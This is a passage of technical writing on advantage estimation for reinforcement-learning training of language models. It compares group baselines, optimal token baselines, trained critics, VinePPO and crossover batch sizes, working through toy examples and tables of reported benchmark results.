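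*SelectTTRL* (October 2026) still works within the limits of majority voting. It keeps TTRL's reward and update rule and only selects which questions to train on. Not every model's accuracy declined. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on 7,500 problems with internal rewards alone, its accuracy rose throughout training, which they attribute to its extensive mathematical knowledge. The longest tests by He and colleagues used a general model with 1.7 billion parameters. Models whose confidence tracks correctness more closely might train for longer before they collapse, but these experiments do not show how much longer.

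## Checking an advantage estimate for bias and variance

Confidence rewards change the goal of training, but it is harder to tell whether many other signals do. More rollouts reduce an estimate's variance but not its bias, which is the difference between its average update and the true gradient. One can find most biases on paper by checking what each term depends on, but variance must be calculated or measured.

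### Sorting the terms on paper

We can check an advantage estimate by writing a token's weight as the reward that follows it plus other terms. For each of these terms, we hold the text before the token fixed and imagine that the policy resamples the token and everything after it.

A term in the advantage estimate is state-only if it would stay the same had the model sampled a different token. Such a term acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt pass this test, and Shen and colleagues point out that rewards earned before the token do too.

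A term telescopes if it is the difference between the scores of neighbouring prefixes. The sum of these differences from a given prefix to the end of the answer depends only on that prefix if the score after the last token is zero. Kang and colleagues build this condition into VIMPO by fixing the implied value at zero once the answer is complete. The cancellation fails if the final score is not zero, or if later differences get less weight, as they do in GAE when $\lambda$ is below 1.

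Any remaining term depends on the token in another way, and it changes the average gradient unless it has the same average after every token. In the toy example, the expected gradient for A's logit should be 0.15. A term that averages $f(A)$ after A and $f(B)$ after B adds $0.25\,(f(A)-f(B))$ to it. A term that favours B by 0.6 reduces the expected gradient to zero, and a larger one reverses its sign. Developers sometimes want such a change, as with a KL penalty.

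Some signals multiply the advantage instead of adding to it. A factor that depends only on the state changes how much a position contributes to the update, but not which token the update favours there, whereas one that depends on the token can change both.

| Signal | Class | Effect on the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer's reward, RLOO's mean, a prompt's past success rate | State-only | None |
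| Group mean that includes the rollout's own reward | Token-dependent | Shrinks it by $(G-1)/G$ |
| Division by the group's standard deviation, GN-IVO's target shares | Rescaled group rewards | Reweights prompts |
| Division by answer length | Token-dependent factor | Favours long wrong answers over short ones |
| POISE's probe, reading the other rollout | State-only | None |
| The same probe, reading the rollout itself | Token-dependent | Shrinks it unevenly |
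| Critic at $\lambda=1$ | State-only | None |
| Critic at $\lambda<1$ | Telescoping, cut short | Adds the critic's errors |
| Prefix scores, summed to the end | Telescoping | None |
| Progress under a prover, current step only | Telescoping, cut short | Adds the prover's preferences |
| Rewards split by attention | Token-dependent | Can favour the worse token |
| Marks for good spans, scores for correct steps | Token-dependent | Rewards padding |
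| Log-ratios of an optimal policy | Token-dependent | Correct for the KL-penalized goal, one token at a time |
| PRIME's token rewards | Telescoping to a learned score | Adds a second outcome reward |
| iStar's step rewards, VIMPO's actor term | Token-dependent | Reinforces earlier changes, right or wrong |
| Entropy offset without a cap | State-only | None |
| Entropy bonus | Token-dependent | Changes the goal on purpose |
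| Entropy weight | State-only factor | Reweights positions |
| TIDE's weights | Token-dependent factor | Can penalize a token for what follows it |
| Majority votes and confidence rewards | Replacement for the reward | Reinforces what the policy already prefers |

The table describes the first update on a batch, before PPO's clipping can disturb the cancellation of state-only terms.

### One score for every token

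With an exact baseline of 0.5, a GRPO-style score gives +0.5 to every token of a successful rollout in the toy example and −0.5 to every token of a failed one. B gets credit in the successful rollout B, C, but the expected gradient is still right because B appears four times as often in failed rollouts as in successful ones.

The noise is in different places, though. The next table compares this score with exact advantages. For the second token, $\nabla\log\pi$ is the derivative with respect to C's logit, with D's logit fixed. After A, it is +0.2 if the policy samples C and −0.8 if it samples D.

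| | Exact advantages | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| First token: single estimates | Always 0.15 | +0.25 (80% of rollouts) or −0.25 (20%) |
| First token: variance | 0 | 0.04 |
| Second token after A: single estimates | 0.04 for C, 0.64 for D | 0.10 for C, 0.40 for D |
| Second token after A: variance | 0.0576 | 0.0144 |

Both columns average 0.15 for the first token and 0.16 for the second, and the variances after B are the same as after A. At the first token, the exact advantage removes the randomness of the second token. No randomness follows the last token, so the value serves only as a baseline there, and 0.8 is a worse baseline than 0.5.

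Exact advantages distribute the variance differently across the three logits (one at the prompt, one after A and one after B) but don't reduce the total. Over a whole rollout, the variances add up to 0.0704 with exact advantages and 0.0672 with the group score.

Exact advantages should help much more on long answers. Their mean squares, summed over all the tokens in an answer, equal the variance of the answer's reward, which in the toy example is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The group score has a mean square of 0.25 at every token, so the difference is large over a thousand tokens, unless the largest advantages coincide with the largest gradients, as they do at the toy example's second token.

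### The baseline with the least variance

A baseline does not change the average gradient, so the best one minimizes the mean square of the estimate. Write $s$ for $\nabla\log\pi$ of the sampled token. Setting the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2]$ with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

This is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to tokens with large gradients. After A, successes contribute 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 to the denominator and failures contribute 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, so $b^*=0.032/0.160=0.2$. With this baseline, C gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and D gives −0.2 × −0.8 = 0.16, so the variance is zero. For any other baseline, the variance is $0.16\,(b-0.2)^2$. With no baseline ($b=0$), it is 0.0064, a ninth of the variance when the value is used as the baseline.

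Sampling D, the unlikely token, produces a large gradient, so the baseline has to be close to D's reward. If the choice of token didn't affect the expected reward, the formula would give the value. Most steps in a solution hardly change the chance of success, so the value should be close to the best baseline at most positions and far from it at the few decisive ones.

The baseline that Li, Lan and Qi derived for reused batches minimizes the variance of the objective, not of its gradient. For fresh rollouts, this baseline is the mean reward, which is 0.8 after A. The reduction in gradient variance that they measured may be real, but their derivation does not imply it.

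Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, turn the gradient formula into a practical method without a critic. Computing $\|s\|^2$ for every token would need a separate backward pass each time, so they use the squared gradient with respect to the logits:

$$\hat w_t=1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)^2$$

After A, this is 0.08 for C and 1.28 for D, twice the squares used above because it counts both logits. All positions share the same weights, so a gradient at one token can add to or oppose the gradients at others. Li, Xu and colleagues assume that they mostly add up. They therefore weight each rollout by its total $\hat W_t=\hat w_1+\dots+\hat w_t$ up to the current position, and compute one baseline per position for a group of $N$ rollouts:

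$$\hat B_t=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\hat W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^N \hat W_t^{(i)}}$$

This baseline can change from one position in the answer to the next, but it does not depend on what the rollout has written so far. In the toy example with a large group, it is 0.5 at both positions, the same as the group mean, although the best baselines are 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B. It is therefore optimal only among baselines that use a single number per position, and only under the assumption about shared gradients.

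The next table shows the reported scores averaged over AIME 2025, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. All runs used 16 rollouts per prompt, and each score is the best that a run reached.

| Baseline | Qwen3-8B-Base, reasoning only | Qwen2.5-7B, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 | 45.6 |
| RLOO | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| One weighted baseline for the whole answer | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| SimpleTIR (filters out invalid tool runs) | – | 54.5 |
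| Optimal token baseline | 61.5 | 58.4 |

Training with the token baseline stayed stable, while the competing runs collapsed after a sudden jump in gradient size. Four rollouts per prompt worked about as well as 32 and used about two thirds fewer tokens. The experiments included no comparison with a trained critic.

The formula includes each rollout's own reward and weight, which causes a bias. This bias is large in very short answers, although Li, Xu and colleagues call it negligible. For four one-token answers that start after A, the average gradient is 0.084 instead of the unbiased 0.16, whereas Dr. GRPO's would be 0.12. One token changes the running total much less in a long answer, so the bias there should be closer to Dr. GRPO's. Leaving the rollout itself out of both sums removes the bias.

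### Groups as sets of pairs

How much does it cost to estimate a prompt's value from the group instead of knowing it? Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, answer this with a classical tool, the U-statistic, which is an average over all pairs of observations. They analyse GRPO with a leave-one-out mean and no division by the standard deviation, which makes it the same as RLOO. Its gradient for one prompt is the average over pairs of rollouts of

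$$\tfrac12\,(S_i-S_j)(R_i-R_j)$$

where $S_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability. For A's logit in the toy example, a pair contributes only if its rollouts start with different tokens and earn different rewards. The pair A, C and B, D contributes +0.5, and the pair A, D and B, C contributes −0.5. The helpful pair is 16 times as common, and the average is 0.15.

The theory of U-statistics then splits the variance into two parts. The first is the variance of an ideal method that knows the prompt's exact value, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. The second comes from estimating that value and shrinks roughly as $1/G^2$. For A's logit, the variance with two rollouts is 0.0625, about three times the ideal method's 0.02. Compared with the ideal method at the same number of rollouts, the variance is 30% higher with eight rollouts and 3% higher with the 64 used in DeepSeekMath.

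The ideal method uses only the value at the prompt, 0.5, and not the values after A (0.8) or B (0.2), so exact token advantages can still do better. The optimality result of Zhou and colleagues also covers only baselines that depend on the prompt alone, and it assumes that the squared size of a rollout's gradient is uncorrelated with its reward. The toy example meets this assumption by symmetry, but a prompt that ended just after A would violate it because its failures have much larger gradients than its successes.

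Zhou and colleagues also study the trade-off between larger groups and more prompts. They find that the best group size depends on the training data and the model architecture but not on the number of training steps. If that holds generally, developers can use short training runs to choose the group size for longer ones.

### How shared tokens cancel

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's log-probability just before and just after a single GRPO update, on the same rollouts. Nearly half of the tokens flipped, meaning that their probability moved against the sign of their advantage. The share of tokens whose probability rose was almost the same in successful and failed rollouts, and the changes were similar in size. Flipping became much rarer when the update used only successful rollouts.

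The explanation is that an update for one token also changes the others. To first order, with step size $\eta$ and $N$ tokens in the batch, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k}A_k\,\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of token $k$'s log-probability. If only the output layer is trained, $\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$ is the similarity of the two hidden states times a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. For two occurrences of the same token, this factor is $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, which is 0.25 if both have probability 0.5 and 0.0001 if both have probability 0.99. For different tokens it is usually close to zero. Tokens therefore influence each other mainly when they are identical and the policy was unsure of both.

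Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. All eight contain the phrase "we need to find", so the four updates that raise the probability of its tokens cancel the four that lower it. The word "factor" appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one, so its advantages sum to +2. Its probability then rises even in the wrong rollout, where its advantage is −1. According to the cancellation hypothesis, this is how GRPO assigns credit to tokens even though it scores only whole rollouts.

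Cheng and colleagues tested the coupling more directly by removing selected tokens from the loss and checking whether a given token's probability would have been higher if they had been kept. This was true in about 50% of cases when the removed tokens were chosen at random, and 75% when they were identical to the given token and had been predicted with low confidence. When the removed tokens met only one of those two conditions, it was true in at most 66% of cases.

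They also tested whether the tokens that gain probability lead to success more often than their alternatives. For each sampled token, they generated 256 continuations from the state before it and 256 from the state after it. They then divided the difference in success rates by one minus the token's probability, which compares the token with its alternatives. For A in the toy example, this gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, the difference between the values after A and after B. In both successful and failed rollouts, tokens that had gained probability scored higher on this measure on average than tokens that had lost it, but only by a few thousandths. The standard error for a single token is up to about 0.04 even before the division, so the effect can be seen only by averaging over many tokens. It was largest among the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy, and it grew with the number of rollouts.

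Two changes to the batches follow from the hypothesis. Training software often splits a batch at random into mini-batches for successive updates. If a mini-batch contains two successes from a group but none of the group's failures, shared phrases get a push of +2 instead of 0. Query-preserved mini-batching keeps all rollouts for a prompt in the same update. Reward-balanced batching collects rollouts until successes and failures are both well represented, then discards the surplus. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

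| Model | GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gains are on a model whose GRPO run collapsed, so they mostly reflect stability. The GRPO baseline also lacked DAPO's filter for groups with equal rewards, and balancing may provide some of the same benefit. Keeping prompts together is easier to recommend than discarding rollouts by reward, because it adds no overhead and does not bias the gradient, while discarding rollouts changes how much different prompts count. As printed, the discarding rule requires the rarer outcome to make up more than a share $\tau$ of the batch, which is impossible for the two models with $\tau$ set to 0.5, so the intended condition is presumably at least half.

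The hypothesis plausibly explains how averaging over rollouts separates good tokens from bad, as in the toy example, where A appears in four successes for every failure. But it adds no information to the estimate, and a decisive token that appears in only one rollout still gets whatever score that rollout earned. The finding that different tokens barely influence each other is also hard to reconcile with the optimal token baseline, which assumes that gradients across an answer reinforce one another. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, weighting by the running total worked better than weighting by the current token alone, so their assumption may still be useful in practice.

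### Value gradients in the backward pass

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reason why training works without a critic. A value gradient describes how the expected reward would change if a hidden state changed slightly. Computing the policy's gradient passes a derivative back to every hidden state. The paper proves that this derivative equals the value gradient on average if the policy produces smooth, continuous outputs with added noise instead of discrete tokens.

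In a real language model, derivatives cannot pass through a sampled token, but they can still flow from later positions to earlier ones through attention. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the resulting error at each position by a constant times $\sqrt{H/\log|\mathcal V|}$, where $H$ is the token entropy and $|\mathcal V|$ the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the square root is 0.03 for an entropy of 0.01 and 0.24 for an even choice between two tokens.

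This bound is weakest where credit assignment matters most. In the toy example, the first choice affects the reward only through the token that the policy samples, and the derivatives miss that path. The experiments do not settle the matter, because the task was to copy a label from A to D and the reward depended on a single answer token. The reward was also the probability of the right label rather than a pass/fail result. Across 20 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the theory's score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from GRPO. That may help in choosing a checkpoint to train, but it does not test credit assignment in a long answer. The hypothesis also leaves the estimator unchanged, so it cannot make a biased one safe.

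### Measuring true values from prefixes

The most direct test of a token-level signal is to restart the policy from points inside an answer, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did to check PPO's critic. The same procedure can check a reward model, a log-ratio or an entropy score:

1. Take unfinished answers from the current policy and sample several different next steps for each.
2. Complete the answer many times from each step and average the rewards.
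3. Check whether the signal ranks the steps from the same point correctly, since telling easy problems from hard ones is not enough.

The number of continuations limits how small a difference this test can detect. At a success rate of 0.5, an average over 256 continuations has a standard error of 0.03, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.044, so a difference of 0.1 between two steps is barely detectable. With nine continuations per step, the standard error of the difference is 0.24, which is too large to judge a single pair of steps.

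Nine continuations can still be enough for training, because errors average out over many rollouts. Nine is the default in VinePPO, which uses the change in estimated value across a reasoning step as the advantage of every token in that step. The estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations $K$, because new continuations do not depend on the rest of the original rollout. In the toy example, the variance for A's logit is $0.1025/K$, which is 0.034 for $K=3$, slightly below the group score's 0.04, and 0.011 for $K=9$. In experiments with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

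Kazemnejad and colleagues report that 70 to 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value throughout training, whereas PPO's critic reached 65% only late in training. These percentages depend on how many steps are already close to certain success or failure. When the true value is 0.5, the average of nine continuations cannot be within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible averages are 0.44 and 0.56. VinePPO also picked the best of five next steps far more reliably than the critic. VinePPO's errors shrank toward the end of an answer, as outcomes became more certain.

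For a solution with ten equal steps, sampling nine continuations from each of the nine points between steps generates about as much text as 40 full answers per training rollout. Fast generation software kept the slowdown much smaller than that amount of text suggests.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step, relative to PPO | Up to 5 times | Up to 2 times |
| Steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
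| Total time needed to match it | 3.0 times less | 1.5 times less |

VinePPO also beat RLOO and GRPO on both models and both mathematics datasets with the same number of training rollouts. That number excludes the extra continuations, so the comparison in hours is fairer. The method would need far more compute for reasoning models that write tens of thousands of tokens. An agent can restart from the middle of a task only if its tools and environment can return to an earlier state.

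The critic's poor performance may not be inevitable. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes critics' instability to how they are optimized. It finds that a well-pretrained critic closely approximates the chance of success over the later part of a rollout, where Kazemnejad and colleagues saw the largest errors. It therefore makes sense to run the prefix test on a trained critic before replacing it.

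### Telling bias from noise in a training run

The cause of a training collapse cannot be identified from the collapse alone. With summed process scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed within 25 training steps because the reward favoured the wrong steps, while the GRPO runs of Li, Xu and colleagues seem to have failed because of noise. Changing the run is usually more informative than re-examining its curves.

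| What to try or watch | Sign of bias | Sign of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from an earlier checkpoint with four times as many rollouts per update | The same failure returns | The failure comes later or disappears |
| Repeat the run with other random seeds | All runs drift the same way | The runs scatter |
| Compare the training reward with checked answers | One rises while the other falls | Both fluctuate together |
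| Remove the token-dependent term, or set $\lambda=1$ | Accuracy improves, even if updates get noisier | Accuracy changes little or gets worse |
| Read successful and failed answers | Both acquire the same habit, such as padding | No consistent pattern |
| Follow the size of the gradient | Often smooth | Sudden jumps before accuracy falls |

Li, Xu and colleagues also monitor the variance directly. They multiply each rollout's squared advantage by its total $\hat W$, average over the rollouts, subtract the squared length of the mean gradient, and divide by the number of rollouts minus one. The total $\hat W$ comes from gradients of the logits, while training software normally logs the gradient of the model's parameters, so the subtraction is valid only after a conversion.

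Low variance is no evidence that an estimate is right. With the critic that ranks A below B, $\lambda=0$ gives A's logit the same wrong gradient, −0.05, in every rollout, so the variance is zero. The group score has the wrong sign in one rollout out of five, but the average over a batch of eight has the wrong sign only about 1% of the time.

Some failures come from neither bias nor variance in the advantage estimate. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the policy can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the rollouts do not come from exactly the policy being trained. In experiments by Li, Xu and colleagues, correcting for this mismatch stabilized GRPO on plain reasoning but not on tasks with tools. Their lower-variance baseline kept training stable on both, and kept the mismatch small on plain reasoning. A growing mismatch can therefore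 result from noisy updates as well as cause failure, so it is worth testing a larger batch before adding a correction.

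## When a trained critic is worth its cost

Many of the critics that developers abandoned were initialized from a reward model and trained mostly on their own earlier predictions. Both choices do little harm when training on 50-token summaries, but they can ruin training on solutions of several thousand tokens. Later work fixed both problems. Whether a critic with these fixes is worth training depends mostly on how many rollouts go into each update and how much time and compute each rollout takes.

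### Why value heads failed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with PPO's usual settings. The model's answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell as they shortened. The automatic check did not score length, so the cause had to be in the advantages.

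The critic was a copy of a reward model, and reward models tend to give unfinished answers low scores. Its predictions therefore rose along each answer, which inflated the advantages of the earliest tokens the most. If the rise had been the same whichever token was chosen, its effect would have canceled on average. The damage therefore probably came from tokens that made an answer look more complete, such as a token that starts the conclusion instead of a second check.

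The critic's training targets were also part of the problem. Many implementations compute them using GAE with $\lambda=0.95$, so the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for later tokens.

Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), from Yuan and colleagues, first trains the critic on rollouts from a frozen policy until its loss levels off. During the main run, the critic learns from observed rewards ($\lambda=1$), while the policy's advantages use a lower $\lambda$. The next table gives accuracy on AIME problems with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

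| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO, with $\lambda=1$ for the policy too | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO, with $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, with $\lambda=0.99$ for the policy | 41.9 |

With twice the context, VC-PPO reached 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. The length of critic pretraining also seemed to matter. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150, though some of the difference may be noise.

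Yuan and colleagues state that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation covers only the prediction used as the baseline. At $\lambda<1$, the advantage estimate also uses the critic's predictions for later states, so better critic targets reduce the critic's bias but do not remove it.

*VAPO* (2025) kept both repairs and introduced the length-adjusted $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha H)$ that Wei and colleagues also use. The GAE weights then sum to about $\alpha H$, which grows with the answer's length $H$, whereas at $\lambda=0.95$ they sum to about 20 for any long answer. Trained with VAPO, the same 32-billion-parameter base model scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, more than 10 points above DAPO. But unlike DAPO, VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, so the critic may not account for the whole lead.

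PRIME found that one value head did no better than having no baseline. Results like this are weak evidence against critics trained in another way.

### Smaller critics

A critic can be smaller than the policy it trains. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic. The policy improved, but less than with a full-size critic. Averaging the predictions of two small critics hardly helped, because both started from the same pretrained weights, were trained on the same data and behaved almost identically. Averaging two equally good critics halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 2.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.95.

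Liu and colleagues therefore divided each prompt's rollouts between the two critics. A 14-billion-parameter policy trained this way, with two 1.7-billion-parameter critics, outperformed one trained with a full-size critic. Peak memory fell by 20%, and each step took about 20 seconds less. The reported gains over PPO were more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3% for the two larger ones, after training on only 5,000 problems. However, this scheme needs several rollouts per prompt, while an ordinary critic can work with one.

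In runs that reused their data heavily, setting the advantage to zero at the 20% of positions where the critics agreed most added about 6 points. Agreement depends only on the state, so this reweights positions in the same way as an entropy weight.

### Critics that see the solution

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy never sees. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls such a critic a privileged value function. At $\lambda=1$, the gradient stays unbiased if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution, a grading rubric, and the other rollouts for the prompt with their rewards all meet this condition. Later tokens of the same rollout do not, because they depend on the next token.

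A reference answer makes the correct values easier to learn but does not change them, because the prompt already determines the answer. To judge a half-filled Sudoku grid, an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle, whereas a privileged critic only has to compare the grid with the solution.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku. The privileged critic achieved the highest training reward in every setting, and its gain over an ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku. The ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on Sudoku and on the program task. Each result averages two or three runs and measures reward during training, not accuracy on new tasks. The critics also required two more machines with eight GPUs each, for a total of four instead of two on the puzzles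 and six instead of four on Sudoku.

The main experiments used $\lambda=1$. In a separate test on the puzzles, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.999888 clearly improved both critics. With the limit of 8,192 tokens, this value corresponds to $\alpha\approx1.1$ in the length-adjusted formula. A search that tries only 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would miss it.

Giving the critic privileged information may help little in mathematics. When Wei and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer and a solution, its predictions at the last token explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% without them. But the policies trained with and without this information differed by at most 0.3 points in average accuracy on five benchmarks.

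### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi and colleagues looked for the remaining causes of instability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems, but PPO with $\lambda=1$ improved at first and then collapsed.

The first change was to PPO's clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With a limit of 1.2, a token can go from 0.8 to 0.96 but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Limiting the absolute change in probability instead made training stable at $\lambda=1$ but not at 0.99, where the critic's errors enter the advantages. The 0.99 setting was kept as a stress test for the critic.

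An ordinary value head can output any number, and here it predicted values outside the possible range of rewards, 0 to 1. Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) passes the head's output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, a critic output of 0 becomes a prediction of 0.5, and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. Bounding the predictions this way stabilized the runs at $\lambda=0.99$. Training the critic on observed outcomes, as VC-PPO does, made learning in these runs faster and steadier.

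BPCO also does not divide advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, as many PPO implementations do. If the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the baseline is exact, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes the updates about ten times larger when there is almost nothing left to learn. Removing the division reduced overfitting in the small test but helped only modestly on a larger dataset. The final recipe uses a length-adjusted $\lambda$ with $\alpha=0.4$, which leaves the final reward with about 8% of its weight at the first token.

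On 40,300 mathematics problems with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO with one rollout per prompt beat Dr. GRPO with 16, at the same total number of rollouts. It also beat Dr. GRPO on one of two 30-billion-parameter models and tied with it on the other. In a test that used rubric scores from a model judge, BPCO learned faster, but the group baseline eventually caught up. Showing the critic the rubric did not improve results further.

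Qi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods at an equal number of rollouts leaves out the computation and memory the critic uses. Their method also needs the reward range to be known, which is the case with an automatic check but often not with a reward model.

Trained critics have also returned in released models. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used one in the later stages of training a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, and released the critic's weights. The model scores 94% on AIME 2026, but this score reflects the whole training pipeline, so it does not show how much the critic contributed.

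### Alignment, noise scale and the crossover batch size

Most of these comparisons use a single batch size (the number of rollouts per policy update). *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei et al.) varied it systematically in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but differed in how they estimated advantages. The runs also varied the task and $\alpha$, which controls how much PPO relies on its critic.

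Their explanation concerns the gradient's direction, because optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. Alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true gradient. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and more rollouts cannot raise it. The noise scale, $v$, is the variance of a single rollout's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. At $v=400$, a batch of 400 rollouts contains as much noise as signal.

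If $\mu$ is the average gradient, the gradient of a batch of $B$ rollouts has an expected squared length of $\|\mu\|^2(1+v/B)$. Its component along the true gradient averages $c\,\|\mu\|$. Dividing this component by the typical length gives the approximate cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+v/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has $c=0.80$ and $v=100$, while GRPO has $c=0.95$ and $v=400$. These invented values illustrate the typical pattern, in which bootstrapping reduces noise but adds bias.

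| Rollouts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Setting the two cosines equal gives the crossover batch size:

$$B^*=\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,v_{\text{GRPO}}-c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\,v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2-c_{\text{PPO}}^2}=\frac{0.64\times400-0.9025\times100}{0.9025-0.64}\approx631$$

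PPO's gradient points closer to the true gradient than GRPO's does up to about 630 rollouts, beyond which GRPO's is closer. With lighter bootstrapping, PPO might instead have $c=0.94$ and $v=200$, which would move the crossover to about 9,150 rollouts. Both cosines are 0.93 there, so the choice hardly matters.

Longer answers tend to raise the crossover. Each token adds a term to the gradient, and these terms are uncorrelated, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the variance can grow in proportion to the length. If both noise scales in the example grew tenfold, the crossover would move to about 6,300.

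Wei and colleagues tested this account on two simulated control tasks, where about two million episodes gave a nearly exact reference gradient. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 for a running robot and 0.015 for a pendulum. Lengthening episodes from 5 to 200 actions raised GRPO's noise scale from 144 to 4,032 for the robot and from 13 to 533 for the pendulum. On the pendulum, GRPO outperformed heavily bootstrapped PPO ($\alpha=0.1$) from 4 episodes per update upward with 5-action episodes, from 256 upward with 25-action episodes, and only at 65,536 with 200-action episodes.

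### Results on mathematics and terminal agents

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 10,000 problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens and three runs per setting. The terminal agents were 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models that ran commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, with one run per setting. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

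| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
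| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped most with small batches, and the benefit was larger and lasted longer on the terminal tasks. With large batches, GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO but only matched the less bootstrapped versions, as in the example with $c=0.94$.

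At equal batch size, PPO takes more computation than GRPO because it also trains the critic. But on the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and it took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Adding all of the critic's one-time pretraining, about 50 GPU-hours, to this run brings PPO's total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 rollouts per update, however, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts reached the highest average with less computation than any run with 4,096.

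It is less clear whether anyone should use 2,048 rollouts per update on such tasks. On the two benchmarks, PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ and 512 rollouts scored 38.8, practically the same as GRPO with 2,048. On 500 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, however, the PPO run scored 62.3 and the GRPO run scored 70.8. The larger batch therefore improved performance on the training kind of task, but the improvement did not carry over to the benchmarks.

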